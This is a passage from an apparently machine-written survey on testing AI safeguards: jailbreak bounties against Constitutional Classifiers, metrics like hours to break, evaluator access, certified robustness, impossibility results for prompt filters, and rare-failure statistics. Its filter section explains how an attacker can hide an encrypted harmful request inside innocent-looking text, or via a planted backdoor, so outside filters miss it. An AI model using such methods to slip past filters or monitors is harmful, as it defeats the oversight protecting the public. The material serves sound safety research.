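Davies sees a slight tendency for more capable models to do better, and thinks that companies' spending on safeguards matters far more. With only about 20 models, though, an R² of 0.097 could easily arise if there were no relationship or a fairly strong one. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. The result does show that more capable models are not always safer from attack, since there were clear exceptions.

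Gray Swan has held more competitions like this, limited to hidden instructions, in late 2025 and five times between January and August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week bounty that Gray Swan runs with several AI companies. Participants attack agents in the software that customers use instead of a simulation, which removes one of the main doubts about the 2025 results.

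### Bounties for Constitutional Classifiers

Bounties have been the main way to test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These AI filters check users' questions and the model's answers, mostly to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes down what is allowed and forbidden, has a model generate examples of both, and trains the filters on them.

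*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a bounty with a top prize of $15,000 and 183 active participants invited by Anthropic. To win the prize, a participant had to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody won the prize.

The filters they faced were a prototype that would have blocked 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for any company to sell. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, but at first tested it only with automated attacks. The 3,000 hours of human testing on the prototype therefore provide little evidence about the practical version.

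Anthropic opened a practical version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The total effort was not much greater than in the first bounty, so the new filters were probably easier to beat. But the public event also had different questions and more participants, and it's hard to tell how much each difference contributed to the result.

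*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of these filters. The first filters examined only the model's reply, so attackers could disguise harmful content in a form that made sense only alongside the question. The new ones examine the question and reply together. To save money, a cheap check screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more expensive filter. Some of the checks use the model's internal signals instead of its words. In about 1,700 hours of human testing, nobody found a jailbreak that gave full answers to all eight target questions, and the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If both figures hold up, Anthropic has eliminated most of the over-refusal that made the prototype impractical.

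However, whether a test finds a "universal jailbreak" depends heavily on how the term is defined. A participant who got seven full answers out of eight would not count as successful here, while FAR.AI's leaderboard requires success on only 75% of requests, and OpenAI's private testers needed only several examples. Someone trying to make a weapon might need only the two or three answers they couldn't find elsewhere.

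Anthropic's automated grader, like FAR.AI's, checks each answer against a prepared list. It also considers whether the answer offers concrete steps, but it can't establish that the procedure would work in a laboratory. AISI points out that its own tests have a similar limit. They measure how often a model complies, but not whether its information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### What "hours to break" measures

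The time it takes to break a system is easier to understand than a success rate, and it relates directly to the purpose of safeguards, to make misuse slow and difficult. But Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric", and AISI is looking for better ones. The same system can take minutes or weeks to break, depending on who attacks it and what they know beforehand.

Attackers' prior knowledge has an especially large effect on how long a jailbreak takes. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With it, AISI's experts may need less time to jailbreak the next system even if the safeguards have improved. Davies also expects attackers to keep becoming more sophisticated. AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026, compared with over seven hours for the system tested in 2025, but this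 doesn't show that GPT-5.5's safeguards were weaker. One test was about hacking and the other about biology, and the attackers had learned a lot in between.

Inside information also shortens the time. An outsider attacking GPT-5.6 could not have read the monitor's reasoning and would have had to guess why an attempt failed. OpenAI may also suspend the account of someone who keeps trying, an obstacle that the hours don't reflect. But an outsider has no launch date to meet and can keep trying for months.

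Total hours are even harder to interpret when many people take part. Suppose each attacker has a 1% chance of finding a jailbreak in each hour of work. One person would need 100 hours on average, but 200 people working at once would have an 87% chance of finding one in the first hour. Now suppose instead that the jailbreak requires 40 hours of study by a single person. The 183 participants in Anthropic's first bounty averaged about 16 hours each. If none of them had worked much longer than that, they would not have found it, although their combined time was 75 times the 40 hours required.

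The biggest difficulty is that a jailbreak only has to be found once. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and posts it online, a novice may need five minutes to copy it. With 1,000 users, the average time per person, including the expert's seven hours, is about five and a half minutes. AISI's 10-minute result is an example, since its expert used an attack that someone else had published. How long safeguards on closed models protect the public therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer notices and blocks a shared jailbreak, which tests of discovery time do not measure.

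FAR.AI's estimates in dollars avoid some of these problems, because another team can repeat the automated search and should get a similar result. But these estimates leave out the effort of inventing a new attack, which expert hours are meant to measure. An estimate in hours is most useful when reported with the testers' experience and access, the attacks they already had, and the point at which they would have given up.

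### Who decides what testers can publish

Readers often can't get those details, because testers depend on the company for access and the company usually has a say in what they publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in June under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the test. METR says so at the top of the post, but readers can't know whether OpenAI asked for changes.

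In autumn 2026 two companies, including Anthropic, gave outsiders more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff would have access similar to employees' and would publish their results. Six people from METR received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also expects evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

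OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

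Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This may matter more than the amount of access, because readers can allow for a test's limits if they know what the testers were unable to examine. The GPT-5.5 result, for example, would have been misleading if OpenAI had mentioned the six-hour jailbreak and the later fixes but not AISI's failure to verify the fixes.

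These agreements have so far done little for jailbreak testing. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. The public learned about the human attacks on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 mainly through OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's unflattering results, but the GPT-5.6 card doesn't name the four private firms or give the number of jailbreaks they found.

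AISI is independent of the companies, but according to The Star, it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a working jailbreak would let novices use it. AISI also has no regulatory power, so it could tell OpenAI that it expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 but could not delay the launch.

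## What can and cannot be proved

A model that withstands every attack tried by people or programs might still fail against a better attacker. For a defined set of inputs, a certificate removes that doubt by proving that the model's output cannot change, or can break a rule only within a stated bound. Such sets usually contain far too many inputs to test one by one. The usual limit, a change of up to 8 brightness levels in each color value of each pixel, allows about 10^3,780 altered versions of a single CIFAR-10 photograph.

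### Bound propagation on a tiny network

Suppose the mushroom app is a network with two inputs, brightness a and b, on a scale from 0 to 10. It computes

h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a − b), score = h₁ − h₂ − 1

and answers "poisonous" if the score is above zero. The max(0, ·) step, called a ReLU, is the standard way to make a network more flexible than a weighted sum. A photograph of a poisonous mushroom has a = 5 and b = 3, so h₁ is 8, h₂ is 2 and the score is 5.

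Bound propagation sends ranges instead of single numbers through the network. If each input may change by 1, a lies between 4 and 6, and b lies between 2 and 4. Then a + b is at least 6 and a − b is at most 4, so the score is at least 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. The app therefore labels every photograph in the set "poisonous".

If each input may change by 2, the same method gives h₁ ≥ 4 and h₂ ≤ 6, and a lowest score of −3. That proves nothing, because the −3 assumes that a is 3 in the first unit and 7 in the second. The verifier can do better by splitting the problem at the point where the second ReLU switches on:

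- If a ≥ b, then h₂ = a − b and the score simplifies to 2b − 1, which is at least 1.
- If a < b, then h₂ = 0 and the score is a + b − 1, which is at least 3.

The score is positive in both cases, so the answer is proved. If each input may change by 3, no proof exists, because a = 2 and b = 0 give a score of −1. The verifier returns this input as a counterexample.

Splitting can take a very long time, since 300 units that can each be on or off have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Good verifiers avoid most splits by carrying formulas such as 2b − 1 through the network instead of just numerical ranges. But no known method is fast for every network. One set of test problems in the field's annual competition consists of logic puzzles translated into networks with a single hidden layer. A verifier that was fast for every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

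### The 2026 verification competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers gave 13 tools the same networks, properties and time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. On the main track it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others.

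The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but size is only part of the difficulty. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The competition's two image transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The task is to prove that they withstand changes of one brightness level.

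Researchers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The table gives results for four such networks on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Allowed change | Network | Right on unaltered images | Proved right under every allowed change | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2 levels | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8 levels | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
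| 8 levels | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2 levels the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust. The verifier ran out of time on so many images that the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. At 8 levels it ran out of time on few images, so a faster verifier would hardly help. The standard network's robust accuracy at 8 levels is at most 36.83%, about half the 73.71% that the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scores under attack. Developers currently have to choose between a high score that a new attack might lower and a low score that is proven to hold against every attack within the rules.

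A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, did so 94 times, and the winner once. Rounding also makes proofs less reliable, because many verifiers model networks with exact numbers, while computers run them with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that separate software can check.

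### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. The noise added to each brightness value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The method requires no analysis of the network's internal workings. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019.

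Let p be the probability that the network gives the leading answer for a noisy copy. With two classes, the majority answer stays the same for every image within a distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes (ℓ2). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16, if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the cloud moves straight towards a flat boundary, and every copy beyond it gets a wrong answer. If p is 0.99, that boundary starts 2.326 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A move of 0.5, or one standard deviation, reduces the distance to 1.326 standard deviations, and the leading answer still gets at least 90.8% of the copies. After a move of 1.16, the centre is on the boundary, and the leading answer may get only half of the copies.

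For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of 5 brightness levels in every value but not a change of 8. For an image with 150,528 values, the size VGG-16 uses, the same radius doesn't cover even a one-level change in every value.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it by sampling. If the network gives the same answer for all of 688 noisy copies, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The certificate has the same confidence, so a developer who certifies 10,000 images this way should expect up to ten certificates to rely on a lower bound that is above the true p. More sampling increases the certified radius slowly. Even 100,000 samples that all give the same answer raise it only to about 1.9.

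The method works for networks of any size, but the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. A product therefore has to run the network hundreds or thousands of times for each image. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image, which makes the answers less accurate.

### Certificates for text

Text has no agreed set of allowed changes like the pixel budget, so existing certificates for it cover only narrow cases.

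safeNLP, a set of problems in VNN-COMP, concerns filters that recognise medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers reword a sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and use a verifier to try to prove that a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new rewording may land outside the box.

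Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a certificate for prompt filters in 2023. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request. The system runs its filter on the full prompt and on 20 shortened versions, each one token shorter than the last, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions must be the original request, so the attacker gains nothing from the added text. But the filter also checks an honest user's prompt 21 times, which makes a false alarm more likely, and the guarantee fails if the attacker rewords the request itself.

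Robey (2024) describes a related defence, SmoothLLM, in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's replies. Its guarantee assumes that changing a few characters makes the attack fail. This is plausible for a computer-generated string of odd symbols, but not for a persuasive story in plain English. The human attackers described in the previous section mostly have no reason to use such fragile strings, so neither certificate would protect much against them.

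### Certificates for natural changes

Slanted handwriting or a moved camera can change every pixel by a lot, so proofs about small pixel changes don't cover them. Robey's thesis includes a way to certify a classifier against such changes using a second network, called a generator. The generator takes an image and a few numbers describing a change, and produces the altered image. Researchers connect the generator to the classifier and verify the two as one network. The proof then covers a range of those few numbers instead of a range for every pixel.

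VNN-COMP includes problems of this kind for handwritten digits, where the change is a slant. The proof covers every image the generator can make within the stated range. It doesn't apply to real slanted digits that look different from the generator's, so someone has to check by ordinary testing how closely the generator imitates real ones.

Another set of problems uses a detailed 3D map of a room, instead of a generator, to calculate what a camera would record from a new position. The proofs cover movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. An indoor robot's camera moves much further than that between pictures.

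### The gap between the property and the purpose

A verifier proves only the property it is given. In VNN-COMP's problem for Yolo, a system that finds objects in pictures, the network passes if at least one of its boxes still identifies the original object after the picture is altered. It could also report objects that don't exist and still pass. In a car, such errors could cause dangerous braking for pedestrians who aren't there, and ruling them out would require proving another property.

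An app that answers "edible" to every photograph is perfectly stable even when it is wrong, like the robot that ignored its instructions, and a verifier could prove its stability instantly. The competition's certified accuracy avoids this problem because the test images have known labels. A user's new photograph has no label, so the app can at most certify that small changes to the photograph wouldn't alter its answer.

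Proofs are most useful where people can describe the whole task in a few numbers. ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, uses neural networks with 300 units and only five inputs each, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Engineers can write rules for ranges of these inputs, and a verifier can check whether the networks follow the rules for every value in those ranges instead of relying on a sample of flights. A proof about the advice does not establish that the sensors are accurate or that the pilot will follow the advice.

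### The Ben-David bound on error in a new setting

A hospital that wants to use a tissue classifier would like a guarantee about its error on the hospital's own slides. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for classifiers with two possible answers:

error_new(f) ≤ error_old(f) + D + λ

D measures how much the old and new inputs differ, using the family of classifiers that f belongs to. Two classifiers in the family may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and D is the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If the old error is 5%, D is 10 percentage points and λ is 4%, the new error is at most 19%.

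The proof takes a few steps. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest combined error.

1. In the new setting, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree there at most D more often than in the old setting.
3. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding up these errors gives the bound.

The hospital can estimate D from unlabelled slides, but λ depends on the right answers in the new setting. If people send the mushroom app the same photographs as before, but doctors have reclassified the species in 30% of them, D is zero and a previously perfect app now has an error of 30%. λ accounts for the whole increase, and no analysis of the photographs alone could reveal it.

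The bound therefore rules out nothing by itself, and the true error may be far below it. In a companion paper the same year, Ben-David and others proved that neither a small D nor a small λ is enough without the other. Guaranteeing accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled data therefore requires an assumption about how the right answers have changed. With some labelled slides from the new hospital, the developer can measure the error directly.

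### Learning from several settings

Developers often train a model on data from several hospitals, hoping it will work at any hospital. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) study when this works. They assume that each training setting provides unlimited data and that the features that determine the right answer appear in the training data in all their forms. Under these assumptions, a model that is right everywhere must at least perform as well as possible in every training setting and keep all the information that determines the answer.

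Those conditions are necessary but not enough. One way to guarantee success is to train on settings that cover every combination of real and misleading features, but nobody can check this with data from five hospitals. Vuong and colleagues also argue that some popular methods do harm, because forcing data from different hospitals to look alike inside the network may discard information the model needs. This would help explain Dong and colleagues' finding that specialised training methods often gain little over ordinary training.

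Computing time can also be an obstacle, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* They construct data in which one hidden combination of features predicts the answer in every setting, while a misleading feature's link to the answer varies. An exhaustive search could find the right combination from a reasonable amount of data, but it would take exponential time. Any fast method would also solve a problem they assume is hard, that of finding a few useful features among many useless ones.

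This result covers the worst case, and real data may be much easier. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in a simpler statistical model, if the settings differ enough in every misleading direction, the amount of data needed falls with the square of the difference. Doubling the difference therefore cuts the data needed to a quarter. A developer may learn more from three very different hospitals than from ten similar ones. If the misleading features behave the same way in every hospital, even unlimited data may not reveal which features to trust.

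### When a detector for unfamiliar inputs is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues studied out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors that train only on familiar inputs and later receive a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. The problem counts as learnable if a single training method, given enough data, gets as close as desired to the best possible detector for every permitted kind of unfamiliar input.

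If any kind of unfamiliar input may turn up, no method can do this, except in trivial cases. Suppose dark photographs make up 10% of the familiar inputs to the mushroom app, and half of all inputs in use are unfamiliar. If 90% of the unfamiliar inputs are also dark, accepting dark photographs causes errors on 45% of all inputs, while flagging them causes errors on only 5%. If none of the unfamiliar inputs are dark, accepting dark photographs causes no errors, while flagging them still causes errors on 5%. The training data are identical in both cases, so the same method produces the same detector, which can't be the best in both.

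Learning fails here because familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Even without overlap, it can fail if the family of detectors is too limited to draw the boundary wherever it might be needed. Fang and colleagues also proved that learning is possible in some cases, including problems with a finite number of possible inputs, no overlap, and a rich enough family of detectors.

The theorem shows that developers can't train a detector on familiar data alone and then trust it against every kind of unfamiliar input. A good detector for a particular use may still be possible, but developers need some information about what it will face, such as knowing that most of the unfamiliar inputs to the app will be other species of mushroom.

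### Limits on filters for harmful prompts

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can recognise harmful prompts. They assume that the filter cannot inspect the model's internal workings and must let through a large and varied supply of innocent prompts. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles take little time to make but a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

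In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. A program that writes innocent prompts can use random digits to choose between words. The attacker replaces those digits with an encrypted copy of the request. Good encryption looks random, so the resulting prompt looks the same as the others. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves a puzzle to get the key, and reads the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

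In the main version of the puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, a product of two secret primes. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, a solver squares the number ten times, keeping only the remainder each time, and gets 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, and raise 2 to the remainder, 4, which also gives 16. With a very large t and primes hundreds of digits long, this shortcut saves almost all the work.

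The theorem shows that no outside filter that uses less computing power than the model it protects can work for every possible model. But Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof was built only for that purpose, and commercial models may not behave like it. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. That is a good reason for caution, but a theorem about some models does not establish their broader conclusion that outside filters cannot make a model safe. Developers can avoid the theorem's assumptions by giving the filter as much computing power as the model or, as Anthropic has done, by letting it use the model's internal signals.

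If the attacker and the model share a secret, for example because someone planted a backdoor during training, the result holds against much more powerful filters. It also needs only the weaker assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For a single message no longer than the secret, it needs no assumption about what is hard to compute.

A separate theorem covers filters that check the model's replies, even filters with more computing power than the model. In that proof, whether a reply is harmful depends on a hidden puzzle that neither the filter nor the model can solve in a practical amount of time. Ball and colleagues suggest a realistic parallel, a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. The theorem doesn't apply where harm is easy to recognise, which is why a simple program could stop every password leak in the tests of prompt injection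 defences.

### Hardness assumptions after the AI results of 2026

The theorems by Ben-David and Fang are about what can be learned from data, so faster algorithms don't affect them. The filter theorems assume that some problems are hard to compute, and AI systems made progress on several such problems in 2026.

The main time-lock puzzle fails if the filter can find the two primes quickly. RSA encryption depends on the same problem being hard, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. An easier attack on small keys does not affect the theorem, because the attacker in it can choose larger primes. Only a fast method for numbers of any size would overturn this version of the result.

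On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA, but the full effect on puzzles of this type is not public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

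Ball and colleagues mention other time-lock puzzles based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic also found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. A group of cryptographers reviewed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It works only on lattices with extra algebraic structure, and at present it would take far more computing than older attacks on the systems in use. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. A puzzle based on unstructured lattices would therefore still support the theorem.

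In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. None of the filter theorems assumes it. According to CIRG, the refutation leads to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, but these are still far too slow to be efficient by the theorems' definition. The refutation also doesn't give a fast method for planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. This problem motivates the assumption that Zhou and colleagues make.

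Verifiers can be made to solve the same logic puzzles, so the refutation also removes a theoretical reason to expect verifying a neural network to take exponential time in the worst case. But the new algorithm does not help verifiers in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still tries every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

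## Inferring rare failures from a limited number of tests

Proofs cover only narrow sets of inputs, so for most systems testers must estimate the failure rate from a sample. The sample is least informative when the system passes every test. That result limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but the rate may still be above zero.

### The rule of three

Let p be the share of inputs on which a system fails, and let testers draw n inputs independently from the same source as the inputs in use. The system passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes a clean run only 5% likely:

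(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million requires 3 million tests without a failure. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of jailbreaking Claude and GPT uses the same factor of 3.

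The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 0.3% would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that this particular system's failure rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) distinguishes the two claims.

The rule also fails if the tests aren't independent. A set of 1,000 questions might consist of 100 problems, each worded ten ways. If a model that solves one wording always solves the other nine, the set counts as only 100 tests and the bound is 3%. Road tests have a similar problem, since one mile of motorway is much like the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out what an assessor can conclude when he doubts that successive miles are independent.

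### Repeated attempts

The same formula gives an attacker's chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attack has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 5,000 times has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. A system with this weakness still has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. Real attempts are often not independent, as Gray Swan's repeated prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 showed, so persistence usually helps an attacker less than this calculation implies.

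Sampling many replies to each request can reveal far more failures than testing each request once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most predictable reply to each request, it provided harmful help for 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 varied replies to each, it provided harmful help at least once for 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

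An AI graded these replies, so some of the 74.0% may be grading errors. But the low figure for Olmo suggests that the grader rarely mistook a refusal for harmful help.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers reached the limits of testing decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for one failure. By the rule of three, they would need about 340 years without any failure to show with 95% confidence that the software met the requirement.

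Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took six programs whose failure rates had fallen with each repair, and assumed that the rates would keep falling at the same pace. Finding just the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the one-in-a-billion target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

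Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how long a program is likely to keep working after t₀ hours without failure. For an observer with no earlier opinion about its reliability, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, a program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death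 rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data from about 96 fatal accidents.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would support the same claim about injuries. The 12.5-year estimate also depends on the size of the fleet. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that 10,000 cars could cover the distance in about six weeks, but by then the public would already be sharing the road with them. Waymo's cars had driven roughly that far without a driver by June 2026.

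### Prior evidence

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer tests. Many assessors could defend a partial statement about the failure rate, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000", though few can assign a probability to every possible rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the most pessimistic set of probabilities that fits such a statement and updates it with the test results.

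For example, the developers of the mushroom app might be 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 photographs. They want to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. The most pessimistic view that fits their opinion is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above one in 1,000. After n clean tests, their confidence is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n ],

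where θ = 0.9, ε = 1/10,000 and b = 1/1,000. This reaches 95% after about 830 clean tests, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. If the developers had been only 50% confident at the start, they would need about 3,270.

The saving therefore depends on whether the 90% was justified. A good record with earlier products supports it less than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a company's last n products all met the standard, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. After ten successes out of ten, this is 92%. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Someone who tests a program for a thousand hours and then claims that it will probably run for a million without failing must have more or less believed this before testing.

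*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the tests count only for the version of the software that the assessor tested. Developers update language models every few months, so they would need to repeat the tests each time or have good evidence that the update did not make the model less safe.

### Simulation and deliberate sampling

Testers can sometimes run trials much faster than they would occur in real use. Butler and Finelli consider a system that receives one input a day in use, but that testers can run on each input in a tenth of a second. They calculate that the one-in-a-billion test would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million. Flight-control software already receives at least ten inputs a second, so this approach saves almost no time. Testers also have to check each output, which often takes longer than producing it.

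Kalra and Paddock's report recommends supplementing road tests with simulators and staged scenarios, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication. A simulated mile can replace a real one only if the simulator produces dangerous situations as often as the road does and the car reacts to them in the same way. In the robot tests described earlier, success in simulation accounted for only about half of the variation in real-world success. A simulator also leaves out any hazard its designers didn't think of.

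Testers can instead concentrate on cases where they expect failures, then adjust for how common those cases are. If 1% of the photographs sent to the mushroom app show mushrooms at dusk, and the app fails on 2% of those and on no others, its overall failure rate is 0.02%. A random sample of 1,000 photographs would contain a failure less than one time in five. A sample of 1,000 dusk photographs would contain about 20 failures, and multiplying that sample's failure rate by 1% would give an estimate of the overall rate. But the estimate will be too low if the app also fails on photographs that the testers assumed were easy.

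Importance sampling is the general form of this correction. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request. They altered the model's internal signals to make a copy that gives harmful replies more often, drew k replies x₁ to x_k from the copy, and computed

estimated rate = (1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i) / q(x_i).

Here h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model writes the reply, and q is the probability that the copy does. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure.

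The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For the formula to work, the copy must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can. If it rarely produces some of them, a small sample will probably miss them and the estimate will be too low. The comparison left out requests that led to no harmful replies in 10,000 ordinary samples. Some of the paper's estimates, as low as five in a trillion, were too low to check by ordinary sampling.

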